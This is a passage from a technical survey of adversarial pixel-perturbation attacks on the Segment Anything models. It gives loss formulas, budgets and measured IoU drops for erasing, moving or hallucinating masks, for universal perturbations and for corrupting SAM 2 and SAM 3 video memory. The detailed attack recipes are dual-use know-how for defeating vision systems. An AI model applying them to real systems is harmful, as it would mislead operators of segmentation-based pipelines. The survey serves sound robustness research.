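Here yᵢ is SAM's output for pixel i, given the altered image and the known click. The five pixels contribute 1, 256, 324, 225 and 0, for a total of 806. The clip removes the 16 that the last pixel would otherwise add, and keeps that pixel from affecting the gradient unless its output rises above −10. The "max" in the loss for detector misses has the same effect.

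The target is −10 rather than zero because a pixel with an output of −0.1 could easily return to the mask, for example when software rounds the colour values to save the file. To compute the gradient, the attacker runs all of SAM with the same click at every step and works back from the outputs to the colours.

### How much of the mask survives

Zhang and colleagues clicked on a random point in each picture and compared SAM's masks before and after the attack. The average IoU fell from 1.0 to 0.039 with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and to 0.0094 with ten steps of PGD.

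A larger test from the same month found less complete damage. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, attacked the largest version of SAM on 11,186 pictures from SA-1B, the dataset Meta used to train it. For each picture, they chose an annotated mask and clicked a random point inside it. The table shows the IoU for the clicked object, which was 0.911 before the attack. SegPGD is a version of PGD designed for segmentation models.

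| Budget | FGSM | PGD | SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.753 | 0.709 | 0.766 |
| 1/255 | 0.706 | 0.660 | 0.725 |
| 2/255 | 0.673 | 0.419 | 0.535 |
| 4/255 | 0.656 | 0.278 | 0.399 |
| 8/255 | 0.651 | 0.235 | 0.347 |

PGD causes most of its damage by a budget of 4/255, half the common one. FGSM hardly improves with a larger budget, as one would expect if the direction in which to shift each colour value to help the attack soon changes as the perturbation grows.

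The scoring and the choice of loss each explain part of the gap between 0.235 and 0.0094. Huang and colleagues counted only the best of SAM's candidate masks for each click, so an attack had to spoil all of them to get a low score. In their main test, the attack increased SAM's own training loss, which any wrong mask could do. On 200 driving images from the KITTI dataset, they also tried a squared-error loss like that of Zhang and colleagues. At 8/255, PGD cut the IoU from 0.597 to 0.191 with the training loss and to 0.106 with squared error. Single-step FGSM still left an IoU of 0.357 with squared error, so the almost complete removal that Zhang and colleagues achieved in one step may not be typical.

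Huang and colleagues also report an mIoU that falls only from 0.954 to 0.607 under the strongest PGD attack on SA-1B. This drop looks far milder because their mIoU averages the object's score with the background's, which stays at 0.98. The figures in the table are the right ones to compare with those of Zhang and colleagues.

The attack mostly shrank the masks. The best mask covered 95 per cent of the object's pixels before the attack and 37 per cent after it, but still left out more than 99 per cent of the background. In many pictures, the mask therefore still covered part of the object. Some masks grew instead, such as one that spread beyond the frame of a train window.

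A known box works about as well for the attacker as a known click. In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) used 100 pictures that each showed one person. They used Grounding DINO to turn the word "person" into a box, then kept that box fixed while they attacked SAM with repeated small FGSM steps. They tried to invert the mask, so that SAM would outline everything except the person. The IoU with the original mask fell to 1.4 per cent. The largest change to any colour value averaged 11.6 out of 255, somewhat above the usual limit. An empty mask would also have an IoU of zero with the original, so this score shows only that SAM stopped outlining the person, not that it outlined the surroundings instead.

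### Making SAM draw a chosen mask

Zhang and colleagues also found that an attacker can control what SAM outlines. To enlarge a mask, they reversed the loss to push every output towards a positive value. In their example, one click then produced a mask covering the entire picture.

For a mask of a particular shape, each pixel needs its own target. Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, write out this loss, with target values taken from Attack-SAM:

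L = Σᵢ (yᵢ − tᵢ)²

The target tᵢ is 40 for pixels that should be in the new mask and −10 for the rest. The table shows four goals for the same five pixels, with 1 for a pixel in the mask and 0 for background. The original mask is 0 1 1 1 0.

| Goal | New mask | Smallest change to the outputs | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 0 0 0 0 0 | Pixels 2, 3 and 4 down by just over 6, 8 and 5 | Miss |
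| Enlarge | 1 1 1 1 1 | Pixels 1 and 5 up by just over 9 and 14 | Mislocation |
| Move right | 0 0 1 1 1 | Pixel 2 down by just over 6, pixel 5 up by just over 14 | Mislocation |
| Replace | 1 0 0 0 1 | All five, in the directions above | Miss, with a hallucination or a mislocation |

Moving this mask takes about as much total change as removing it, 20 compared with 19. But removal pushes all the outputs the same way, while moving the mask means lowering the output at one pixel and raising it at another, even though both depend on the same stored image vectors. Zhang and colleagues found it harder to move a mask than to add a copy of it elsewhere in the picture, because moving it also means erasing the original.

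With this loss, some of the attack's effort goes into pixels that need no change. For the move to the right, the five pixels contribute 1, 256, 1,024, 1,225 and 2,916 to the total. Pixels 3 and 4 are already where the attacker wants them, yet they account for about two-fifths of it because their outputs of 8 and 5 are well short of 40. A clip like the one in ClipMSE would avoid this.

A replaced mask is a hallucination if it outlines something that isn't in the picture. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a click on a dog gave a mask that included a person's legs. The legs were in the picture, so this was a mislocation, though an incomplete one because part of the dog's mask remained. In other examples, a click on a dog gave a circle, a square or the outline of a cow from another photograph. No such object was in the picture, so these masks were hallucinations. If a detector had supplied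 the prompt, the software would label the cow's outline "dog". *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), a study of backdoors, divides SAM's failures in much the same way, into erased, injected and distorted masks.

The evidence for chosen masks is weaker than for removal. Zhang and colleagues show their results mainly through example pictures, and say that small patches of mask sometimes appeared in the wrong places. Zheng and colleagues took target masks from other photographs and measured the IoU between SAM's new mask and the target, so a high score means a successful attack. (The IoU with the original mask would be a poor measure of success, since it is still 0.5 after a perfect move in the five-pixel example.) When they attacked 100 clicks at once, the IoU with the target was 58 per cent on those same clicks. This score fell as the number of clicks rose, so it should be higher than 58 per cent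 for a single known click.

### When the click moves or the model changes

The attack is much weaker when the user clicks somewhere else. When Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations for one click and tested them with another, the average IoU was 0.42, compared with 0.0094 for the known click. They attribute this to SAM building its mask around the click, which makes the perturbation concentrate on that area and do less elsewhere. Computing the perturbation for 100 clicks lowered the IoU to 0.12, and using 400 clicks lowered it only to 0.10.

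The distance between the click the attacker expects and the one the user makes probably matters. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, repeated the one-click attack on 200 pictures, using the smallest version of SAM. They designed the attack for a click at the centre of a region one-third as wide and one-third as high as the picture, then clicked at random inside that region. The IoU at 8/255 was 0.043, about a tenth of the score in Zhang and colleagues' test. The second click often lands on the same object as the first, so a perturbation that hides a dog from SAM when the user clicks on its back will often hide it when the user clicks on its head. With a budget of 2/255, the IoU was 0.21, so an attacker using a weaker perturbation has to predict the click more accurately.

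Switching to a different SAM model protects against the attack better than moving the click slightly. When Shen and colleagues gave the same adversarial images to the largest version of SAM, which has seven times as many parameters, the IoU rose from 0.043 to 0.44. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 lowered it only to 0.32. Zhang and colleagues had also seen partial transfer between models at 16/255. Even images computed to fool an image classifier removed several of SAM's masks, although many remained.

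Small objects tended to survive these transferred attacks, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the small area available for the perturbation. That can't be the whole explanation, because small objects did worse than large ones when the attacker knew the weights and the click. In Huang and colleagues' main test on KITTI, PGD at 8/255 reduced IoU by 76 per cent for the smaller objects and 62 per cent for the larger ones. Transferred perturbations also did more damage to small objects than to large ones in Nguyen and colleagues' detector tests.

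Shen and colleagues object that an attacker would rarely know exactly where a user will click. The objection is fair when a person is clicking, but software often supplies the prompt. An attacker who knows that a system uses SAM's standard grid of points knows every click in advance, although there are 1,024 of them to defeat. When Grounding DINO supplies the box, the attacker can run the same public detector to predict the box. However, Jankowski and colleagues kept the box fixed during the attack. In a working system, the detector would also process the altered image and might draw a different box.

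According to *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025), the need to know the prompt in advance led researchers to attack the image encoder, which runs before the user clicks. By November 2023, *Segment (Almost) Nothing* had shown that a single altered image could make the model fail on most clicks the attacker had not foreseen. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) extends the idea to SAM 3, using one perturbation against click, box and text prompts.

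## Does the attack still work when the user clicks somewhere else?

In published tests on the original SAM, attacks often succeed against clicks the attacker did not foresee. The attacker has to alter the photograph of the cat and the dog before anyone clicks on the dog's ear, draws a box around the cat or runs the standard grid of points. Zhang and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for one click loses much of its effect at another, so later researchers designed attacks to work across prompts.

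An attacker who doesn't know the prompt can compute the perturbation against many sampled prompts, hoping it will also work on the real one. Alternatively, the attacker can damage the stored grid of image vectors, which is the same for every click and box.

### Sampling the clicks

Sampling replaces the loss for one known click with an average over K clicks:

L(δ) = (1/K) Σₖ ℓ(x + δ, pₖ)

Here x is the photograph, δ is the perturbation, pₖ is a sampled click and ℓ is a single-click loss such as ClipMSE.

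Shen and colleagues use this loss to hide one object from clicks inside a chosen rectangle. They average ClipMSE over an even grid of points in the rectangle, spaced, for example, 50 pixels apart. The test click is again random, so it is unlikely to fall on a grid point.

The table shows the remaining IoU in per cent. All the perturbations come from the smallest version of SAM.

| Attack | Tested on | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
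|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click at the centre | Smallest SAM | 20.6 | 10.5 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Grid of clicks | Smallest SAM | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Grid of clicks | Largest SAM | 46.3 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 31.6 |
| Grid with frequency changes | Largest SAM | 45.0 | 17.7 | 9.3 | 11.4 |

The grid helps most at the smallest budget, but it does little to help the attack carry over to another model. To improve that transfer, Shen and colleagues add random noise to the picture, split the result into frequencies (from broad shading to fine detail) and randomly scale each one up or down by about 10 per cent. They average the attack's steps over many such versions, which makes the perturbation less dependent on the details of one model.

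Zheng and colleagues tried sampling clicks for the harder goal of making the model produce masks from another photograph. With 100 sampled clicks, the IoU with the attacker's mask was 47 per cent on 64 new clicks and 58 per cent on the sampled ones. Sampling more clicks raised the IoU on new clicks but lowered it on the sampled ones, because the same small perturbation had to work for all of them.

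This competition is probably milder when the goal is to remove a mask. The attack then needs the same output for every click, an empty mask, whereas a target photograph might require the mask of a cow for one click and of a fence for another. Shen and colleagues also had to cover only a ninth of the picture, which may help explain why their attack left less of the mask than Zhang and colleagues' attack with 400 sampled clicks.

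### Attacking the encoder

Zheng and colleagues then left out the clicks altogether. If E is the image encoder and x* is the target photograph, they minimise

‖E(x + δ) − E(x*)‖²

If this distance reached zero, the mask decoder would receive exactly the vectors of the target photograph and would produce that photograph's masks for any click or box. A perfect match isn't possible within the budget of 8/255, but the IoU with the attacker's mask rose from 47 to 76 per cent. This is the best direct comparison of the two approaches because both were tested on the same model with the same measure. Two other distances scored almost the same as the squared error, at 74.5 and 75.5 per cent.

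The attack was much weaker on the larger versions of SAM, where the IoU with the attacker's mask was only 26 and 23 per cent. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the borrowed features were fragile. To measure this, they add the pixels of the altered picture to those of another picture, encode the sum, and check which of the two it resembles more:

dominance = cos(f_adv, f_mix) − cos(f_com, f_mix)

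The three vectors are the encoder's outputs for the altered picture, the competing picture and the sum of the two. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the sum has a cosine of 0.8 with the altered picture and 0.6 with its competitor, the dominance is 0.2. Zheng and colleagues found that dominance starts near zero and falls as the ordinary attack proceeds, so the altered picture's features become easier to mask even as it comes to resemble the target.

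Their regularisation loss rewards high dominance, and they add it to the squared distance with a weight of 0.01. Comparing each altered picture with many others would be slow and require extra photographs, so they compare it with a single random crop of the original, replaced at every step. This raised the IoU with the attacker's mask to 31 per cent on the middle-sized SAM and 27 per cent on the largest. With a weight of 0.1, the scores fell to 14 and 13 per cent, presumably because the target then had too little influence on the optimisation. The loss therefore helps a little, but most of the targeted effect is still lost when the model changes.

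*Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* (2024) also attacks the encoder, but uses a deformed version of the picture as the target. The attack adjusts the deformation so that it changes the object's structure but gives features that a small perturbation can still produce. The paper reports that steering the features towards a target transfers to other models better than pushing them away from their original values.

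Croce and Hein do use the simpler method in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*. They look for the perturbation that moves the encoder's output as far as possible from where it started:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖², with no colour value changing by more than ε

The researchers tested the attack on the largest version of SAM with 100 pictures from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with hand-drawn outlines. For each of 589 objects, they clicked on the pixel furthest from the object's border and compared SAM's top-ranked mask with the hand-drawn one. Without an attack, the IoU was 59.9 per cent. The table gives the IoU after the attack and the results for a universal version of the attack.

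| Perturbation | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for each picture | 16.7 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| One for all pictures | 59.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

A change of one unit in 255, far too small to see, lowered SAM's score by 72 per cent, although the attack used neither a click nor a mask. In further examples, Croce and Hein gave SAM up to four clicks on the object and four off it, but the extra clicks generally did not restore the correct mask. Boxes also failed in most of their examples, often producing a mask that was almost empty or covered everything in the box except the object. The exception was a box around the entire picture, for which SAM outlines the background. The attack could not fully erase that mask.

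### One perturbation for every picture

Croce and Hein optimize their universal perturbation using the sum of the encoder distances for 100 training pictures. Each step uses ten of these pictures, chosen at random, and scales their gradients to the same length so that no single picture dominates. The universal perturbation is almost useless at 1/255, but at 8/255 it is nearly as damaging as perturbations made for individual pictures.

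Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SAM Meets UAP*, began with the masks instead. They extended the single-picture attack by switching to a new training picture at each step. With a budget of 10/255, the attack reduced IoU to 59.5 per cent on 100 unseen SA-1B pictures, compared with 87.0 per cent for random noise of the same size. When they kept attacking the same picture, the IoU on that picture fell to zero. They concluded that the constantly changing target weakened the attack.

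Their solution treats the perturbation as a picture in its own right, and uses contrastive learning, a method that usually trains encoders to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph. Here the encoder stays fixed and only the perturbation changes. Its loss is

L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / ( exp(q·k₊/τ) + Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ) ]

The vector q is the encoder's output for the perturbation alone, and k₊ is its output for the perturbation added to a random photograph. The vectors kᵢ are stored outputs for 100 ordinary photographs. All these vectors have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine. The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

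After the attack, Han and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.87 between the perturbation and its combination with a photograph, and 0.34 between the perturbation and ordinary photographs. Those averages give a loss of roughly 0.4, compared with log 101, or about 4.6, if the perturbation resembled all 101 vectors equally. The encoder therefore responds to the perturbation in much the same way whatever photograph it is combined with.

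This attack reduced the IoU to 15.0 per cent. It was much weaker without added photographs. When Han and colleagues instead produced k₊ by cropping the perturbation or adding noise to it, the IoU stayed above 80 per cent, and when they shifted its colour, the IoU was 61.6 per cent. The number of stored photographs also mattered, as using only one left the IoU at 38.9 per cent. The SAM encoder's outputs for an attacked picture and its original had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, lower than the 0.55 for two random photographs.

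Han and colleagues' explanation of why the ordinary method fails is probably incomplete. Croce and Hein also change the training images at every step, and their attack works well. Unlike the failed method, it attacks the encoder rather than the masks and uses ten images at a time. Either difference might explain its success, and no published test appears to separate their effects.

The strongest universal results come from an attack that does use masks, *DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024). It gives SAM ten random prompts for each training picture and merges the resulting masks into an outline of the picture's main contents. It then pushes SAM's outputs inside the outline towards −1 and those outside it towards +1, so that objects turn into background and background into objects. The paper calls the attack "prompt-free" because it does not need the user's prompt, but it belongs with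 the sampling methods.

A further loss acts on the picture's frequencies. A wavelet transform, which splits a picture into broad shapes and fine texture, gives

L_freq = ‖low(x) − low(x + δ)‖² − μ‖high(x) − high(x + δ)‖²

Minimising the frequency loss preserves the shapes and disturbs the texture. Zhou and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. They multiply the frequency loss by 0.1 and, within it, the texture term by μ = 0.01, so the texture term has a thousandth of the weight of the mask loss. Even so, removing any part of the attack made it less damaging.

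With 100 training pictures from SA-1B and a budget of 10/255, the perturbation reduced the IoU for single clicks from 77.2 to 0.1 per cent on 2,000 other SA-1B pictures and from 62.8 to 0.9 per cent on COCO. The training pictures need some variety. A perturbation computed only on street scenes left an IoU of about 22 per cent on both collections. Sampling more clicks per picture strengthened the attack up to ten clicks, then weakened it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too many random clicks fill the merged outline with redundant detail.

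These figures are for the smallest version of SAM. When Zhou and colleagues attacked the middle-sized version with access to its weights, the score for clicks on SA-1B fell by 48 percentage points, compared with 77 for the smallest. None of the five older attacks they compared with their method lowered that score by more than about 10 points. But those five came from work on image classification, older segmentation models or single-picture attacks on SAM. They did not test the universal encoder attacks, which would have been stronger comparisons.

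### When the user draws a box

An attack that works for any click may still fail for a box. Zhou and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on COCO using only clicks, and when they tested it with boxes, SAM's IoU fell only from 79.0 to 53.7 per cent. A perturbation computed with boxes and tested with clicks reduced the IoU from 62.8 to 1.1 per cent. The attacker can avoid the weakness against boxes by sampling both clicks and boxes. With five of each per picture, the IoU on COCO fell to 1.5 per cent for clicks and 7.1 per cent for boxes.

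The difference makes sense because a box gives SAM the object's size as well as its location. *Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without an attack, boxes gave an IoU of 94 per cent on SA-1B and clicks gave only 32 per cent.

Long and colleagues combine the two approaches by using prompts to decide which part of the encoder's output to attack. That output has many channels, each mapping one feature across the picture. They set one channel at a time to zero and measure how much the mask changes, first for a click and then for a box. They list the five channels that change the mask most for each prompt type and keep those on both lists. The attack then pushes these shared channels towards the negatives of their original values. Plain encoder attacks weight all changes to the vectors equally, including those that hardly affect the mask, so this selection should waste less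 of the budget.

An attack counts as successful only if the IoU with SAM's original mask falls below 0.5 for both the click and the box. The table gives success rates in per cent on the original SAM, with 20 steps for each attack.

| Attack | COCO, 8/255 | COCO, 16/255 | SA-1B, 8/255 | SA-1B, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for a click | 2.8 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Computed for a box | 12.8 | 35.7 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
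| Shared channels | 15.7 | 60.2 | 36.2 | 75.6 |

The shared channels give a clear advantage at 16/255. At the more common 8/255, the attack beats the one computed for a box by only about 3 points and fails on most pictures. Its success rate on SAM 2 at 16/255 was about half as high (33 per cent on COCO and 37 per cent on SA-1B). Long and colleagues also propose a defence that retrains 512 of SAM's parameters.

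### What the numbers have in common

The next table lists each method's main result on the original SAM.

| Attack | Budget | Test pictures | Prompts used to compute it | Test prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, grid of clicks | 8/255 | 200 from SA-1B | Clicks in a rectangle | Another click in the rectangle | IoU with SAM's original mask: 1.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues, encoder | 8/255 | 100 from SA-1B | None | Click | IoU with the attacker's mask: 75.7% |
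| Croce and Hein, one per picture | 8/255 | 100 from ADE20K | None | Click at the object's centre | IoU with the hand-drawn mask: 59.9% to 7.3% |
| Croce and Hein, universal | 8/255 | The same 100 | None | Click at the object's centre | IoU with the hand-drawn mask: 59.9% to 11.2% |
| Han and colleagues, universal | 10/255 | 100 from SA-1B | None | Random click | IoU with SAM's original mask: 15.0% |
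| Zhou and colleagues, universal | 10/255 | 2,000 from SA-1B | Ten clicks or ten boxes per picture | Same type as in computing | IoU with the annotated mask: 77.2% to 0.1% (clicks), 89.4% to 5.2% (boxes) |
| Long and colleagues, shared channels | 16/255 | SA-1B share of a 2,000-picture sample | Clicks and boxes, to choose channels | Click and box | Both masks below 0.5 IoU: 75.6% |

These results can't be ranked against each other. Zheng and colleagues' 75.7 per cent is an average overlap with a chosen mask, while Long and colleagues' 75.6 per cent is a share of pictures. Zhou and colleagues also report an "attack success rate", but theirs is the drop in IoU in percentage points, so their 77.1 for clicks on SA-1B doesn't mean that 77.1 per cent of attacks succeeded. The reference masks differ too, so Croce and Hein's score falls to 7.3 per cent from 59.9 rather than from 100. The clicks also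 vary in difficulty, since the centre of an object is a better prompt than a random point near its edge.

Comparisons within each study are safer, and they suggest that not knowing where the user will click does little to hinder an attacker who has SAM's weights. Zheng and colleagues' encoder attack, which used no clicks, beat the version that sampled 100 clicks. Croce and Hein's attack did most of its damage with an eighth of the common budget. Box prompts are harder to attack than clicks, mainly when the attacker has prepared only for clicks.

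Changing the picture that the encoder receives may protect SAM better than changing the prompt. SAM's automatic mode can optionally cut the picture into overlapping crops, encode each one separately and combine the masks. In Croce and Hein's examples, this multi-crop setting sometimes recovered several objects, especially small ones, from attacked pictures on which the standard setting had failed. They suggest this is because each crop contains only part of a perturbation designed to work as a whole. But an attacker can prepare for cropping. When Croce and Hein computed 80 per cent of their steps on random crops, between 30 and 90 per cent of the picture's width and height, the new perturbation did more damage than the original in the multi-crop setting and remained effective in the standard one.

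## Does a corrupted frame spoil the rest of a video?

A corrupted frame can reduce accuracy on the clean frames that follow it, with measured losses from slight to severe. SAM 3 lost 8 per cent of its accuracy on the rest of a clip when a universal perturbation covered the first frame. SAM 2.1 lost 78 per cent when the attacker tailored the perturbation to the video. Both models carry information from frame to frame in a memory, which can correct a bad frame or repeat its errors.

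### What SAM 2 remembers

Suppose a user clicks on the dog in the first frame of a video, and SAM 2 has to follow it. The model processes one frame at a time. Its image encoder turns each frame into a grid of vectors, as SAM's does, but before the mask decoder uses the grid, a component called memory attention adjusts it by comparing it with what the model has stored about the dog.

SAM 2 stores two kinds of information (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024). After each frame, a memory encoder shrinks the predicted mask, adds it to the frame's image vectors and stores the result as a feature map, which records where the dog was and what that part of the picture looked like. The model also stores an object pointer, a vector of 256 numbers that summarises the object. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) explains that SAM 2 computes this pointer from the mask decoder's output for the selected mask, so it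 depends on the prompt as well as the picture. In Ravi and colleagues' tests, pointers raised the score on one set of difficult videos from 64.5 to 68.3 but made almost no difference on average across nine other sets.

SAM 2 always keeps the feature map of the first frame, which has the prompt. It also keeps the maps of the six most recent frames and drops the oldest of these whenever a new one arrives, according to *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024). *SAM3RL* (2026) notes that SAM 3's tracker inherited this memory and its replacement rule.

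If an attacker alters only frame 20, SAM 2 processes frame 21 using one corrupted map and six clean ones, from frame 1 and frames 15 to 19, so it may well find the dog. By frame 27, the map of frame 20 has left the queue. But if the model outlines the lamp post in frame 21, it stores that outline as the dog's and can repeat the error in later frames, even after the map of frame 20 is gone.

Altering the first frame should do more harm than altering a later one. SAM 2 has only the memory of frame 1 to use when it segments frame 2, every later memory depends on frame 1, and SAM 2 never discards the map of that frame.

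### Why attacks on SAM lose force on SAM 2

The October 2025 paper *Vanish into Thin Air* tested existing attacks on SAM and SAM 2 with a perturbation limit of 10/255. One of them, DarkSAM, reduced SAM's mIoU by 98 per cent on frames from two video collections, but SAM 2's by only 22 per cent. According to the paper, SAM 2's drop was smaller mainly because the prompt from the first frame and the memories of earlier frames continue to guide the model.

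The evidence for the second reason is a set of example pictures. When the researchers altered one frame in the middle of a video, SAM 2 still outlined the object fairly well. When they altered the preceding frames, and therefore SAM 2's memories of them, the mask on the current frame was visibly worse.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because DarkSAM was about as weak on still images, where SAM 2's memory is empty. It left an average mIoU of 60.6 per cent on stills and 58.8 per cent on videos. SAM 2's newer architecture and more varied training data, which the paper also mentions, probably explain much of the difference.

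In a further test, the researchers computed DarkSAM's perturbation on the first frame and added it to every frame. Even with a budget of 32/255, the perturbation did little damage. The paper concludes that first-frame attacks have limited effect on later frames, but in this test the later frames were perturbed too. The result therefore shows that a perturbation computed for one frame works poorly on others, but leaves open how far damage to the first frame persists.

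### Altering every frame

The paper's own attack, UAP-SAM2, adds one universal perturbation to every frame. To prepare for unforeseen prompts, it divides each training frame into equal regions and places a random prompt in each. In tests with 8 to 512 regions, 256 worked best.

Within a frame, the attack pushes the model to label the object's pixels as background. It also pushes the encoder's vectors for the altered frame away from those of the clean frame and towards those of frames from other videos. To make this second step less dependent on one exact picture, the attack represents the clean frame by the average of the vectors from several randomly modified copies.

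Between frames, the attack lowers the similarity of neighbouring altered frames. Written so that the attacker minimises it, the loss for N frames is

L_between = 1/(N − 1) · Σᵢ cos( E(x̃ᵢ), E(x̃ᵢ₊₁) )

Here x̃ᵢ is altered frame i and E is the image encoder. Two successive frames of a dog normally produce similar vectors, which helps the model match the current frame with its memory. As altered frames accumulated, their vectors became less similar to those of their neighbours and of the first frame. The paper calls this an "avalanche effect". But the encoder runs before the memory, so this loss affects the memory only through the image vectors stored there.

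The paper reports results on six datasets, made from three video collections that were each used once as videos and once as a source of still images. The video tests used 15 consecutive frames from each of 100 videos. The table gives mIoU in per cent for the smallest SAM 2 model, prompted with clicks. Without an attack, mIoU averaged above 76 per cent across models and datasets.

| Collection | Videos, UAP-SAM2 | Videos, best other attack | Stills, UAP-SAM2 | Stills, best other attack |
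|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 37.0 | 42.6 | 27.5 | 50.1 |
| DAVIS | 42.5 | 52.3 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| MOSE | 33.7 | 50.8 | 50.1 | 53.5 |

UAP-SAM2 beats the other attacks on all three video collections, but SAM 2 keeps roughly half its accuracy even though every frame is altered. When the attacker computed the perturbation with boxes instead of clicks, the video scores were higher, at 45 to 49 per cent.

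The paper says that the attack consistently does more damage to videos than to stills, and attributes this to the disruption between frames. Its figures for this model are mixed. With the universal perturbation, the average score was lower on videos than on stills (37.7 against 42.0 per cent), but with perturbations tailored to each input it was higher (44.5 against 38.7). If the memory reliably spread the damage, videos should have scored lower in both cases.

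### Pushing the memory off course

AdvPCS, the September 2026 attack on SAM 3 from *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, works on the memory more directly. Alongside losses that make SAM 3 judge the object absent, it has a loss based on how the memory changes over time. The attacker runs the clean and altered videos through the tracker and records each frame's object pointer, oᵢ, and memory features, mᵢ. The changes from the previous frame are

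Δoᵢ = oᵢ − oᵢ₋₁ and Δmᵢ = mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁

and the attacker minimises

L_time = 1/(N − 1) · Σᵢ [ cos(Δoᵢ altered, Δoᵢ clean) + cos(Δmᵢ altered, Δmᵢ clean) ]

The loss is 2 when the altered memory changes in the same direction as the clean one at every step, and −2 when it always changes in the opposite direction.

Suppose the memory holds only two numbers, and in the clean video they go from (3, 0) to (3, 1) as the dog turns its head. If the altered video takes them from (3, 0) to (3, −1), the two changes point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. UAP-SAM2's loss compares only neighbouring vectors, so it would give the same value, 0.95, for both videos. AdvPCS's loss would not detect a perturbation that shifted every memory by the same amount, because the changes would stay the same and the loss would remain at 2, however wrong the memories were. The other losses have to account for that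 kind of damage.

With a budget of 10/255 on every frame, AdvPCS reduced SAM 3's average mIoU on videos from 77.7 to 18.3 per cent, while UAP-SAM2 reduced it to 29.8 per cent. The paper reports that AdvPCS was weaker without the temporal loss. On stills, AdvPCS reduced mIoU to 2.5 per cent and UAP-SAM2 to 11.6 per cent. SAM 3 retained more accuracy on videos than on stills under both attacks, which suggests that tracking still offers some protection when there are no clean frames. Most of the accuracy that remained under AdvPCS came from box prompts. On YouTube-VOS, for example, mIoU under AdvPCS was 39.6 per cent with boxes and 6.3 per cent with clicks.

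### When the altered frames stop

These results measure damage while the attack continues. To find out how much persists, researchers have to stop altering the frames and score only the clean ones that follow. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, did this with SAM 3. They computed a universal perturbation with a budget of 8/255 using only 100 still images, and added it to the first 1, 7 or 14 frames of 15-frame clips. SAM 3 received a noun phrase on the first frame. The test covered 200 video-phrase pairs from 50 videos.

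| Altered frames | Clean frames scored | Mask AP without attack | Mask AP after attack | Loss in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 47.45 | 43.45 | 4.00 | 8% |
| 7 | 8 | 48.26 | 42.95 | 5.31 | 11% |
| 14 | 1 | 53.94 | 43.58 | 10.36 | 19% |

The last row scores a single frame per video, so it is the least reliable of the three. It also makes the trend hard to interpret. The score after the attack is almost the same in every row, and the loss grows mainly because SAM 3 does better on the last frame without an attack. Other measures show a similar pattern, with the loss rising from 5.29 to 11.15 points in box AP, from 4.58 to 9.34 in cgF1, and from 3.95 to 13.46 in TETA, a tracking score. But all of these compare different sets of frames. Showing that a longer attack does more lasting damage would require scoring the same final frame after 1, 7 and 14 altered frames.

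Even the largest of these losses is much smaller than the loss the perturbation causes directly. On still images, it reduced SAM 3's average mask AP from 59.4 to 18.7, a loss of 68 per cent. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues don't give scores for the altered video frames themselves, but SAM 3 seems to recover most of its accuracy once the frames are clean. One likely reason is that SAM 3 has a detector as well as a tracker. If the detector finds the phrase "dog" in a clean frame, the model can recover the dog even if its memory of earlier frames is corrupted.

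SAM 2 can't search for an object by name. It identifies the dog only from the user's prompt and its own memory, so the damage can last much longer. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) altered only the first frame of each video, with a budget of 4/255. Across 100 videos of 100 frames each, the largest SAM 2.1 model's average of mask IoU and outline accuracy fell from 87.2 to 19.6. The drop would be the same if the model tracked as well as usual in 22 per cent of the later frames and missed the object completely in the rest.

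This attacker had the model's weights and computed a new perturbation for each video. The attack, DistractAttack, runs a clean and an altered copy of the tracker to find distractors, which are regions that the model might confuse with the object, such as a second dog. It then lowers the mask's values on the object, raises them on the distractors and makes the object's features resemble those of the distractors. When the attack only lowered the mask's values on the object, the score was 47.8. The full version used 20 frames of the video to compute the perturbation, but a version that used only the first frame did nearly as much damage, with a score of 22.0.

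In the same study, adding one perturbation to every frame of a video left a score of 51.0, even with twice the budget. Altering one frame therefore did more damage than altering all of them. A perturbation for a single frame has to work on only one picture, and it is the one SAM 2 never discards. The model also received the object's true outline in these tests, so its first memory combined a correct outline with damaged image vectors. Clean pictures of the dog in later frames would then match the stored dog poorly.

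If that explanation is right, most of the lasting failures should be misses. A companion test, in which the model received a box instead of an outline, supports this. After an attack on the first frame, SAM 2.1 produced no mask in 66 per cent of the frames where the object was visible, and placed its mask entirely off the object in 9 per cent.

These results also limit *Vanish into Thin Air*'s earlier conclusion about first frames. When Gebremedhin and colleagues adapted older attacks to alter only the first frame, DarkSAM's losses left a score of 57.6, while UAP-SAM2's left 33.4. First-frame attacks can work well on SAM 2, but DarkSAM is one of the weaker ones.

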